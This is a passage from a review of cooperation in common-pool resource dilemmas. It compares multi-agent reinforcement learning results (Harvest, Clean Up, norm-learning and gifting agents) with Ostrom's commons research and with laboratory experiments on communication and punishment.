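A language model can also program the agents' behaviour, without millions of steps of trial and error. In Gallego's experiments, a model received a description of Gathering or Clean Up and wrote a Python function that chooses an agent's next action. All ten agents ran the same function, which could read the full state of the world and each agent's identity number. The model then saw the results and revised the function three times.

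The best programs collected 4.59 apples per step in Gathering, compared with 1.29 for a simple program that walks to the nearest apple. In Clean Up, where each cleaning shot reduces reward by 1, the best average net reward was 2.75 per step. When the model received only the average reward, its programs averaged 1.79 in Clean Up. They did better when it also received the measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, because a low reward can mean that either too few or too many agents are cleaning. The programs written with this extra information sent more agents to the river as pollution rose.

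In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) added a second model that rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and tools. When the goal was to maximize total reward in Clean Up, the best setup averaged 3.20 per step, but the worst-off agent ended an episode at −211 because the same agents always cleaned. When the goal was to raise the lowest individual return, the total was almost the same, 3.16, and the worst-off agent earned 290. Most of the programs written for this goal made the agents take turns cleaning.

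These agents cooperate because the model writes one program that all of them run. Suppose each of ten agents can clean, which lowers its own reward by 1 and produces 3 apples for the group to share equally. If all clean, each earns 3 − 1 = 2. An agent that stops on its own earns 2.7, since the other nine still produce 27 apples. But when the model tries a program that doesn't clean, all ten agents stop and each earns 0, so the model discards the program. It never tests the case where one agent stops alone and earns 2.7, even though its instructions are to maximise the reward per agent.

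Gallego therefore describes the cooperation as a result of joint optimisation, not as an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The programs show that high and fairly equal returns are possible in these environments, but not that ten owners, each free to replace one agent's program, would keep the programs they have.

### Unfamiliar partners

Most of these scores come from agents that trained together. Melting Pot was designed to test how well agents do with unfamiliar partners. According to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), agents first train in an environment and then play in it alongside others whose policies researchers trained beforehand. The physical rules stay the same, so a drop in performance suggests that the agents have trouble with the new partners. Melting Pot was also the basis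 of a public contest in 2023. Guo and colleagues note that all the academic entrants shrank each square of the map to a single pixel, which removes most of the visual difficulty but leaves the social problem.

Changing an agent's partners can also matter a lot. Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean beside imitators and let several copies of it continue learning together. The copies soon stopped cleaning. In the small version of Clean Up, Morri and colleagues' cooperative agents fired at each other about 11,000 times over training, but about 31,000 times when paired with a PPO agent, although this number varied widely between runs. A single defector can ruin Harvest: Open for the others, but ruining Harvest: Closed took more than one because a defector that had stripped one room still had to find the way into the other.

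### Which results depend on the learner

Overharvesting in Harvest has appeared with deep Q-networks, PPO and the actor-critic method used by Eccles and colleagues. In that last study, selfish agents collected their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through an episode. Groups of five or more selfish learners also commonly neglect the river in Clean Up. These failures come mainly from the incentives, since agents using the same algorithm earn far more when they share a reward.

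The evidence is different for two agents. In the small Clean Up, independent learners using the soft actor-critic algorithm matched the total return of a method that optimises the pair's combined reward, while PPO agents did poorly. Each agent in a pair gets a larger share of the benefit from its own cleaning, so the dilemma is milder and the choice of algorithm matters more. Mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also results largely from naive independent learning. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of that game for patient players, and selfish agents learn it or something like it when they anticipate each other's learning or meet a partner that reciprocates.

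Some remedies have also failed to carry over to new settings. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that inequity aversion did not bring cooperation in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Judging from its formula, this is probably because a strong enough dislike of being ahead removes the gain from exploiting a cooperator but leaves defection as the best reply to a defector. A method in which agents learn to pay each other did produce cooperation, but not after the researchers rescaled the payoffs, even though the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

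Methods for increasing cooperation that leave rewards selfish have mostly worked with two agents. Morri and colleagues point out that an agent in a pair knows who defected and can direct its punishment at that agent. In a group of ten, an agent that stops cleaning in response to one free rider also hurts the eight others.

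## Field studies and laboratory experiments on human commons

People who share a fishery or a forest have much the same reasons to overharvest as the agents in Harvest, but they can also talk to one another, make rules and appoint guards. Researchers have studied how well these measures work by comparing real communities and by paying volunteers to play resource games. Communication helps in both field and laboratory studies, but their results on punishment are harder to reconcile.

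### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's reply

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it. His example was a public pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each has a reason to keep adding animals. Many scholars concluded that a government or a private owner had to take control of such resources.

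Economists already had a mathematical version of the argument for fisheries, which Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, trace to the mid-twentieth century. In an invented example, E boats can catch fish worth 10E − E² a year from a stable stock, and each boat costs 2 a year to run. Four boats catch 24 and cost 8, which leaves the largest possible profit, 16. But each boat brings in 6 and costs only 2, so more boats join until there are eight, when the catch is worth 16, the boats cost 16 and nobody makes a profit. In this model, the stock is three-fifths of its natural size with four boats and one-fifth with eight.

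In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) replied that Hardin had described a resource without any rules. Such open access differs from common property, which a defined group owns and manages. Ostrom described Swiss pastures, Japanese forests and Spanish irrigation systems that communities had managed for centuries, as well as places where users had failed. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) reports that Hardin accepted part of the criticism in 1998 and limited his claim to the "unmanaged commons".

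Ostrom found no single set of rules behind the successes, but she identified eight features, or design principles, that long-lasting institutions tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. Harvesting rules suit local conditions, and what users take out is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
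4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they either are users or answer to them.
5. People who break the rules face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, local groups belong to wider layers of organisation.

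### Guards and fines in Japanese villages

One of Ostrom's cases, drawn from research by the political scientist Margaret McKean, shows in detail how monitoring and graduated sanctions can work. McKean studied three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, whose households gathered wood, fodder and other products from common land in the mountains. For some products, the village headman set the day harvesting could begin.

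Most villages hired guards, called detectives, who patrolled the commons on horseback in pairs. In some villages this was among the most respected jobs a young man could have, and in others all eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anyone report an offence.

For an occasional offence, the detective demanded cash and saké from the offender and kept them. Offenders therefore paid part of the cost of monitoring. They also lost what they had gathered, and had to pay the village a fine to get back their tools and horse. The village's fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how quickly the offender made amends. In the worst cases, the village could shun or banish the offender.

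Detectives also had to use judgement. One detective in Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the opening day. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village still fined them, but accepted a donation to the school instead of the usual saké. If the detective had treated this as ordinary theft, the disagreement over the date might have become a lasting quarrel.

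Small first penalties also limit the harm from mistakes. In the theory of repeated games, players can support cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single offence. If monitors wrongly accuse someone in one season out of twenty on average, cooperation under that threat has only a 36% chance of lasting twenty seasons, even if nobody breaks the rules. Li and colleagues point out that a small initial penalty works as a warning and lets people correct their behaviour without ending cooperation.

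### When a sanction makes restraint worthwhile

Suppose that everyone else follows the rules. A user who also follows them receives R, and one who overharvests receives T, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If monitors detect overharvesting with probability d and impose a sanction F, overharvesting pays on average

(1 − d) × T + d × (T − F) = T − dF.

Restraint therefore pays when

d × F > T − R,

that is, when the probability of detection times the sanction exceeds the gain from overharvesting. With a gain of 3, a sanction of 10 needs a detection probability above 0.3, and a sanction of 4 needs one above 0.75. A sanction of 3 or less cannot deter a purely selfish user, even if monitors catch every offender.

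This version of the condition assumes that offenders keep their extra harvest. In the Japanese villages they lost it, so a given sanction could deter them at a lower detection probability. If an undetected offender gains 3 and a caught one has a net loss of 4, restraint is the better choice when 4d > 3(1 − d), or when d is above about 0.43.

The condition also assumes that other users are complying, in which case a user gains T − R by overharvesting. When all the others are overharvesting, the gain is P − S. If P − S is larger, a sanction that is strong enough to maintain compliance may be too weak to restore it once it has broken down.

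Some saké and a small fine may be too little to deter a single offence. They can still work, partly because an offence now can bring a heavier penalty next time. Ostrom offers another reason, which does not depend on deterrence. Many people will follow a rule as long as most others do, and seeing monitors catch offenders reassures them that they are not being taken advantage of.

### Who pays for monitoring

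Detection takes time and effort, so its probability depends on whether anyone is willing to monitor. Li and colleagues describe a model of this problem by Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom, in which one farmer draws water from a canal while another waits for a turn. The first can take too much, and the second can spend effort watching for it.

Suppose that stealing water gains the first farmer 3 and brings a fine of 10 if the other is watching. Watching costs 1, always detects theft, and earns the watcher 4 when there is a theft to detect. If the second farmer always watches, the first never steals, so watching costs 1 and earns nothing. If the second farmer therefore stops watching, stealing pays again. The only equilibrium is a mixture:

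- The second farmer watches 30% of the time, because 0.3 × 10 = 3 makes the first farmer indifferent between stealing and not stealing.
- The first farmer steals 25% of the time, because 0.25 × 4 = 1 makes the second indifferent between watching and not watching.

In this model, doubling the fine for theft to 20 leaves the rate of theft at 25% but halves the rate of monitoring needed to keep it there, to 15%. Doubling the monitor's reward to 8 halves the rate of theft, to 12.5%.

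In a larger group, a monitor's reward may be worth less than the effort of monitoring. Suppose a patrol takes effort worth 1 and prevents a loss of 6 in a forest that twelve households share equally. The household that patrols gains only 0.5, so it does better to leave the work to others. If every household reasons this way, nobody patrols. This is second-order free riding, and communities have found several ways to overcome it.

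Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, describe Jylachitti Forest in Nepal, where users hired two guards and every household contributed to their pay. With the numbers above, each household would pay about 0.08 and gain 0.5. Someone still has to collect the money, but it is easier to see which household has not paid than which one has been cutting wood at night. The users also supervised the guards. In Dhulkhel, another Nepalese forest, local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and overextraction was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

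For centuries, villages in the Italian Alps used a different arrangement, in which any villager could report an offence and usually received a share of the fine as compensation for finding the offender and going to court (Ostrom, 2005). In some irrigation systems, monitoring takes almost no effort. Cox and colleagues describe farmers in Peru who water one section of land at a time before moving to the next, so neighbours are close by whenever someone draws water and can easily notice if anyone takes too much.

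### What happened across 77 cases

Ostrom derived her principles from a limited number of communities, so later researchers needed to check whether they held elsewhere. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies published after her book. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. The table shows the results for some of the principles or parts of them.

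| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
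| Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was more common in successes than in failures. Success was most strongly associated with having monitors who were users or answered to users, which fits the contrast between the two Nepalese forests. Graduated sanctions were less strongly associated with success, and written rules may poorly reflect what communities do in practice. For example, three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the successful one strictly enforced them.

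The numbers are less reliable than they look. Fewer than half of the cases had enough information to judge graduated sanctions. Cox and colleagues also relied on what each study reported, and a researcher who admires Ostrom's principles may be quicker to notice them in a thriving fishery than in a ruined one. However, studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly as studies that set out to test them, which is some evidence against this bias.

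Cause and effect are harder to establish. One study of forests in the Kumaon Himalaya found that those with guards for more months of the year were in better condition. Another, of 95 community forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, which the researchers attributed to villagers hiring guards when their forest is already in trouble. Monitoring can also look more effective than it is, because a community whose members trust one another may find it easier both to protect its forest and to set up accountable monitoring. Cox and colleagues tested the principles one at a time, so they could not separate the effect of one from the effects of others that tend to accompany it.

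Some critics doubt that sanctions are necessary. Frances Cleaver, who studied water use in the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, found that people preferred to spend time reaching a consensus rather than setting and imposing penalties. The village that seemed best at managing its water also had many other shared activities and lively social occasions. To test whether talking can replace sanctions, researchers need to vary one while holding the other and the resource fixed, which they can do in a laboratory.

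### Experiments with discussion and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared "covenants", agreements that players reach by talking, with "swords", fines that they impose on each other. Ostrom's 2005 book gives the details. In each round, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared resource. If they put X tokens into the resource altogether, it paid them a total of

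23X − 0.25X² cents,

which they divided in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

The group does best with 36 tokens in the resource, where each earns 14 cents. But a player who then moves one more token there gains about 12.6 cents from the resource, instead of 5 from the safe investment, while the other seven lose about 7.9 cents between them. If all eight respond only to their own earnings, they should end up with 64 tokens in the resource. They then get only 39.5% of the extra money that the best use of the resource would have earned them over the safe investment.

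The table shows the share of the possible gain that groups obtained when each player had 25 tokens per round, before subtracting the cost of fines.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine each other | 39% |
| Talk before each round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% |
| Talk and choose their own system of fines | 93% |

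Players who could neither talk nor fine earned slightly less than if they had left the resource alone. When they could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents, they did so far more often than a purely selfish player would. Most fines went to people who had overused the resource, but a few looked like revenge by players who had been fined and picked out someone they suspected. Without talking, fining raised groups' earnings to about the level that theory predicts for selfish players who never fine anyone, but subtracting the fees and fines wiped out that improvement.

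Talking worked better, although nothing bound players to their promises and nobody could see who had broken them. Players scolded the unknown offender, and this often sufficed. Players with 25 tokens each broke their agreements 13% of the time. Those with 10 tokens each, who therefore had less scope for overuse, broke theirs only 5% of the time and obtained nearly all of the possible gain.

The highest score in the table comes from players who had taken part in earlier sessions. Six groups could discuss whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of them adopted fines, and their members broke their agreements 4% of the time. The other two groups obtained 56% of the possible gain and had a 42% defection rate. Since the groups made this choice themselves, those that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

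Later experiments showed how easily outsiders can undermine an agreement. Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker let six of the eight players talk and excluded the other two from the discussion. When the outsiders could invest as much as they liked, the six reached an agreement only 31% of the time and broke half of the agreements they did reach. The group obtained 6% of the possible gain. When the outsiders had to invest between 4 and 12 tokens, the group obtained 80%. Players saw only the total investment, so when outsiders were unrestricted, players could always blame someone else for overuse. These results support Ostrom's principles on boundaries and monitoring more directly than the case studies can, though only three groups played each version.

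Students in a laboratory might also behave differently from people who depend on a real resource. Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran similar experiments in rural Colombia with villagers who used local forests. The villagers earned about 58% of the best possible earnings when they could not talk to each other and 76% when they could. Talking helped less in groups whose members differed more in wealth.

### Punishing free riders and cooperators

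Fines look more effective in public goods experiments. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the working paper behind their 2000 article, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens per round. Every token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained. If everyone contributed everything, each member would end the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

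Without punishment, contributions declined over time. When members could see what the others had given and pay to reduce their earnings, contributions rose, and some groups reached almost complete cooperation. People punished free riders even when the groups changed every round, although they would not benefit from any improvement in the offender's behaviour. The further someone's contribution fell below what the others gave, the more that person was punished. This willingness to punish at a loss eases the second-order problem, because people do some of the enforcement without being paid.

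It also matters whether people accept the system. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. About a third began in the group with sanctions. By the end, more than nine in ten were in that group and contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. Newcomers to the group with sanctions joined people who already contributed a lot and punished those who gave little.

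However, people sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game in 16 cities around the world. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, participants mostly punished those who had given less than they had. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had given more. In some cities, this antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. It was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

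Revenge is one likely motive, since those who contribute most also tend to do most of the punishing. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005) note that participants in these experiments usually do not learn who punished them, so anyone who wants revenge has to guess. Their experiment let groups vote on whom members could punish. No group voted to allow punishment of high contributors, and most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, which led to high contributions and earnings. A rule about who may punish whom can therefore prevent much of the harm, provided the group can agree on one and something enforces it, as the software did in this experiment.

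### A harvesting game in real time

In the experiments described so far, each round involved a single choice of how much to take or give. Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, used a game much closer to Harvest. Five people moved figures around a 29-by-29 grid on a screen and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back at a rate that depended on their density. Each period lasted four minutes and began with 210 tokens. A group that took every token immediately would collect only a few more than 210. A careful group could collect about 665 by keeping half of the grid full for most of the period, then harvesting the remaining tokens just before the end.

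The experiment had 165 people in 33 groups, and each group played six periods. In three of the periods they could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, depending on the group, they could exchange text messages before the period, pay one token during play to take two from another player, or do both. Groups that began with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and were faster in the second and third periods than in the first.

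Being able to talk raised a group's harvest by an estimated 92 tokens per period, over a baseline of about 298. Groups often agreed to wait for a set time before anyone harvested, so the tokens could multiply. The benefit lasted after communication ended. Being able to punish raised the harvest by only about 4 tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. Groups that had been able to punish in the first three periods collected about 32 fewer tokens per period than other groups. When a group had both options and used punishment, its cooperation was less likely to survive the loss of both.

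The behaviour of punished players suggests why. They slowed their harvesting after a punishment when the group could talk, but behaved no differently from anyone else when it could not. Janssen and colleagues point out that a player who loses two tokens without explanation cannot tell whether the objection was to the amount, place or speed of harvesting. Players who could not talk also said that fear of retaliation made them reluctant to punish, and 13% of punishments in those periods did lead to retaliation.

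The agents in Harvest could also punish but not talk, yet their harvest recovered in the original experiment, probably because each hit took a harvester out of play. Punishment in the human game did not remove anyone from play, so it could help only by changing what people chose to do.

The agents in Harvest held territories by force, which can also be compared with human behavior. In 2008, Janssen and Ostrom used an earlier real-time game to study whether people would divide a shared resource into private areas. Keeping outsiders away from a fishing ground is one of the most common ways that community-run inshore fisheries limit the catch.

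### Does punishment help without communication?

Experiments suggest that fines work in public goods games but mostly do not work when people share a resource. A likely reason is that fines are easier to understand in a public goods game, where giving more is always better for the group and players who are fined can tell what to do. With a shared resource, the best level of use is somewhere between none and depletion, and players may not know where.

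*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a direct test of this idea, using a public good whose costs and benefits were nonlinear, unlike those in the earlier games. Punishment did not increase cooperation or the yield, whether or not players could also talk, while talking was much more effective. The length of the game also matters. Janssen and colleagues cite public goods experiments in which the benefits of punishment covered its costs once the game had enough rounds. A long game gives groups more time to benefit from cooperation after the early fines, and real communities last far longer than any experiment.

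Most experiments also leave out much of what makes punishment effective outside the laboratory, because players usually decide alone whether to punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) cite anthropological evidence that people first gossip about an offender, and act only when most of the group thinks a punishment is legitimate. They modelled punishers who signal their willingness and punish only if enough others will join. Because each punisher loses less when they act together, punishment can spread in the model even when punishers are rare at first, and it raises the group's average earnings. Coordinating in this way requires communication, so games that prevent players from talking rule out the kind of punishment that communities normally use.

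Laboratory experiments may also make communication look more powerful than it is. Players in most of these games met for an hour or two in groups of four to eight, and the software showed them exactly how much the group or each member had taken, with no effort on their part. Villagers have to find this out themselves, year after year, often across land that nobody can watch all the time. This difference may help explain why monitors matter so much in the field even though promises alone achieve a lot in experiments.

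Sanctions from outside can make overuse of a shared resource worse. In an experiment by Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis, some groups of Colombian villagers could talk, while others faced a rule that each person should spend no more time in the forest than was best for the group. Each round had a 50% chance of an inspection, in which an inspector checked one of the eight players. Each player therefore had a 1/16 chance of being checked, so full deterrence would have required a penalty more than 16 times the gain from breaking the rule. Standard theory still predicted that this weak enforcement would help somewhat, but the villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. The researchers concluded that outside control had weakened people's concern for the group.

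Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach found something similar in a game where one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Recipients returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and the least when the sender threatened a fine while demanding a large share. The deterrence condition cannot explain this because it treats a sanction only as a cost, while people also respond to who imposes the sanction and whether they think it is fair.

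## Sanctions, contracts and payments among reinforcement learners

Fines did little to help people who shared a resource but could not talk to each other, probably because players who lost tokens could not tell why. The agents in Harvest had a similar problem, since there is no evidence that their rivals avoided hitting careful harvesters. To address this, some later researchers trained agents to punish the same behaviour as the rest of their group, so that an agent could learn which behaviour gets it hit. Others let agents pay one another for restraint or for work.

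### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, describe an agent design called the Classifier Norm Model. It adds four steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the software records what the agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
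2. Every agent receives the records of the whole group.
3. Each agent uses them to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from a single view how likely the group is to punish the agent in it.
4. An agent that fires gains α if its classifier puts this probability at 0.5 or more, and loses β if the classifier puts it lower. An agent that holds fire neither gains nor loses.

Inequity-averse agents fine whoever is ahead, but these agents start with no rule about what to punish. If they happen to shoot non-working agents slightly more often than others during early, mostly random play, their classifiers learn the pattern, and the added reward leads more agents to shoot non-workers.

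Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games where agents must agree on what work to do and also do it. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat berries of three colours and can replant any berry in another colour. A berry grows back faster the more common its colour is, so a field of one colour produces three times as much as a field divided equally among the three. Half the agents get a reward of 2 from a red berry and 1 from any other, while the other half get 2 from a green one. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, the river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster the more unequal the two amounts are, so agents that clean both kinds equally achieve nothing.

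In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and can turn grey if it eats without working. A hit freezes its target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10.

In the Clean Up game, α was 1, β was 2 and an apple was worth 1. An agent that shot a rival to get one apple therefore lost 1 overall if its classifier disagreed with the shot, while shooting someone the group disapproved of earned as much as an apple. In Allelopathic Harvest, α was only 0.2 and β was 0.4.

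The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the Clean Up game 10 times. In both, groups with the classifier earned more on average than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties from second hits and excluding the added rewards for punishing. They fired about as many shots in the berry game and more in the Clean Up game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how agents used their beams. In the berry game, free riding or planting the second most common colour instead of the most common one raised an agent's risk of being hit by more in groups with the classifier than among ordinary learners. Agents could therefore learn from their hits what to do differently, unlike the fined players in the human harvesting game.

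Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Switching to red would have doubled the value of a berry for half the agents without changing it for the rest. But if agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those that do not, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved. They learn only what the group punishes, not whether another norm would serve the group better.

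### Private records and forgotten offences

Vinitsky and colleagues then changed parts of the design, running each version ten times in the Clean Up game. When agents trained their classifiers only on sanctions they had observed themselves, groups still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with public records. Setting both α and β to 0.9 reduced returns slightly. The penalty for a shot that the classifier disagreed with was then smaller than the reward for an apple, so an agent could gain by firing at a rival to get food.

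The most damaging change was to let the classifier keep learning. Returns rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell. The main experiments avoided this by stopping the classifier's training after 50 million steps in the Clean Up game and 100 million in the berry game. The researchers suggest that once agents stop free riding, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may forget that the group punishes it. Alternatively, agents that still fire at random sometimes hit cooperators, and the classifier may learn to recommend punishing them. Under either explanation, the norm lasts because the researchers stop the classifier's training before it gets worse, whereas people can preserve a rule by stating it, even when nobody has broken it for years.

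*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people also learn general rules for punishing new violations by watching others respond to some. In a public goods experiment, *Punish and Voice* found that punishment raised cooperation when it came with a message about the norm. The public record helps agents in a similar way, but it gives examples instead of stating the rule.

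Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that can learn a norm without seeing any punishment. Each agent assumes that the others mostly follow a shared set of rules and works out which rules best explain what they do. As an invented example, suppose an agent gives a 10% chance to a rule against picking apples in another's territory. It expects a passer-by to leave such an apple alone 95% of the time if the rule exists and 20% if it does not. After seeing three passers-by leave the apple alone, the agent should put the probability of the rule at about 92%.

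These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions. They learned duties such as paying whoever cleans the river, and the norms survived when novices replaced experienced agents. But the agents could see everything that happened, had a model of how the world works and chose among types of rule that the researchers had defined. The researchers also built in a penalty for breaking any rule an agent believed in, so the experiment does not explain why selfish agents would obey.

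### Practising on a pointless taboo

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) separates the skill of enforcing a norm from the question of what the norm should be. Agents gather berries of 24 colours, and each berry gives a reward of 4. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts to get only 1 from every berry. By then it has usually eaten others, so it is hard to learn which one was poisonous. Berries are plentiful, so the game is not a social dilemma over food.

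Each population contained 12 agents, and eight at a time played episodes of 1,000 steps. Firing a beam cost the shooter 20 and its target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no taboo, every hit was a loss for both agents.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever hit it received 35, for a net gain of 15, and the hit removed the mark.
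- With two taboos, the same happened to an agent that ate one particular harmless berry. The researchers call this second taboo a "silly rule".

Even if an agent has no other berry to eat, eating a taboo berry worth 4 is a bad choice once the chance of incurring the penalty of 35 exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. But agents face that risk only after others have learned to spot and punish offenders.

Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with taboos first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began eating fewer taboo berries. At first, agents with two taboos ate more taboo berries than agents with one, as expected, but later they ate fewer. They also spent less time poisoned. Some populations with one taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents often, while none with two did.

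In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explain that the skill of punishing transfers from one rule to another. Agents approach and hit an offender the same way whichever berry the offender ate, so a second taboo gives them more practice. Compliance does not transfer, because agents must learn to avoid each taboo berry separately.

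The benefit to the group was limited. Each successful punishment reduced the group's total reward by 20, and each mistaken one reduced it by 55. In the 2020 version, two taboos produced a higher total return than one taboo did, but only in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and the difference was statistically significant in two of them after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it did not rise steadily with any of these.

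The environment defined both taboos, marked offenders and rewarded agents that punished them. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly declare an act unlawful but enforcement was left to private citizens. Detectives in the Japanese villages also profited from the offenders they found, but they first had to catch someone in the act and could judge for themselves how serious the offence was.

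### Gifts that improved the agents' aim

Payments are an alternative to punishment, but a selfish agent may have no reason to make them. In a single round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by giving something away after both have chosen. The other player can foresee this, so the possibility of a gift does not make it cooperate.

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that gifts helped in Harvest. Each of ten deep Q-network agents had the usual tagging beam and a second beam that split a reward of 1 equally among all other agents within range. In one version, the giver lost a reward of 1 for each gift. In two others, gifts came from a separate budget and did not reduce the giver's reward. That budget was 40 per episode in one version and 1 for every two apples collected in the other.

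Agents without gifts first depleted the apples and later recovered, which again reproduced the 2017 result with deep Q-networks. Agents with gift budgets went through the same collapse, from about episode 1,500 to 3,500. Only the agents whose gifts came out of their own rewards avoided it, and they reached their best harvest nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

The main reason was probably early practice with the beam, not generosity. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, and a random gift reduces the giver's reward by 1 if anyone is in range. An agent could avoid the loss by tagging its neighbours, so these agents learned to aim before apples became scarce. While the other groups were overharvesting, agents with gifts fired about a quarter as often as agents without them, yet kept more rivals out of play. As in Köster and colleagues' explanation of the silly rule,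 early practice later helped the group, although here nobody was enforcing a norm.

Lupu and Precup also tested the trained agents with both beams disabled. For part of training, agents whose gifts came out of their own rewards left isolated apples alone more often than the rest. The researchers attribute this to gifts rewarding restraint, but these agents may also have had less need to hurry because they had trained with fewer active rivals. They too eventually became greedy and almost stopped giving gifts. Agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not favour those that gave in return.

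Gifts can do more where cooperation is already an equilibrium. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied coordination games, which have several equilibria, some better for the group than others. Gifting made selfish learners more likely to reach the best equilibrium when trying for it was risky. This helps with the fear in a Stag Hunt, but a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium.

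Other methods have agents hand over a share of everything they earn. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), the share depends on each agent's estimate of its relationship with the recipient. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the smallest transfer that removes a dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this is a quarter of each player's reward. If both give away a share s, defecting against a cooperator yields 4(1 − s), which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once s is above 0.25. Cooperating with a defector yields 4s, which is then more than the 1 from mutual defection. But each player would prefer to keep all of its own reward and still receive a share of the other's, so the arrangement has to bind both players.

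### Learning whom to pay

An agent that learns to give by trial and error has little chance of discovering that a payment now may change someone's behaviour many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built this connection into the learning method. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate network that decides how much to pay every other agent for its latest action. Training repeats four steps:

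1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each updates its policy using the rewards and payments it received.
3. They play again with the new policies.
4. Each agent calculates how a different payment would have changed the others' updates, and how those changes would have affected its own reward from the game. It then adjusts its payments to raise that reward, minus the cost of paying.

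Like LOLA, the method takes account of the other agent's learning, but the agent using it influences the other through payments instead of through its own moves.

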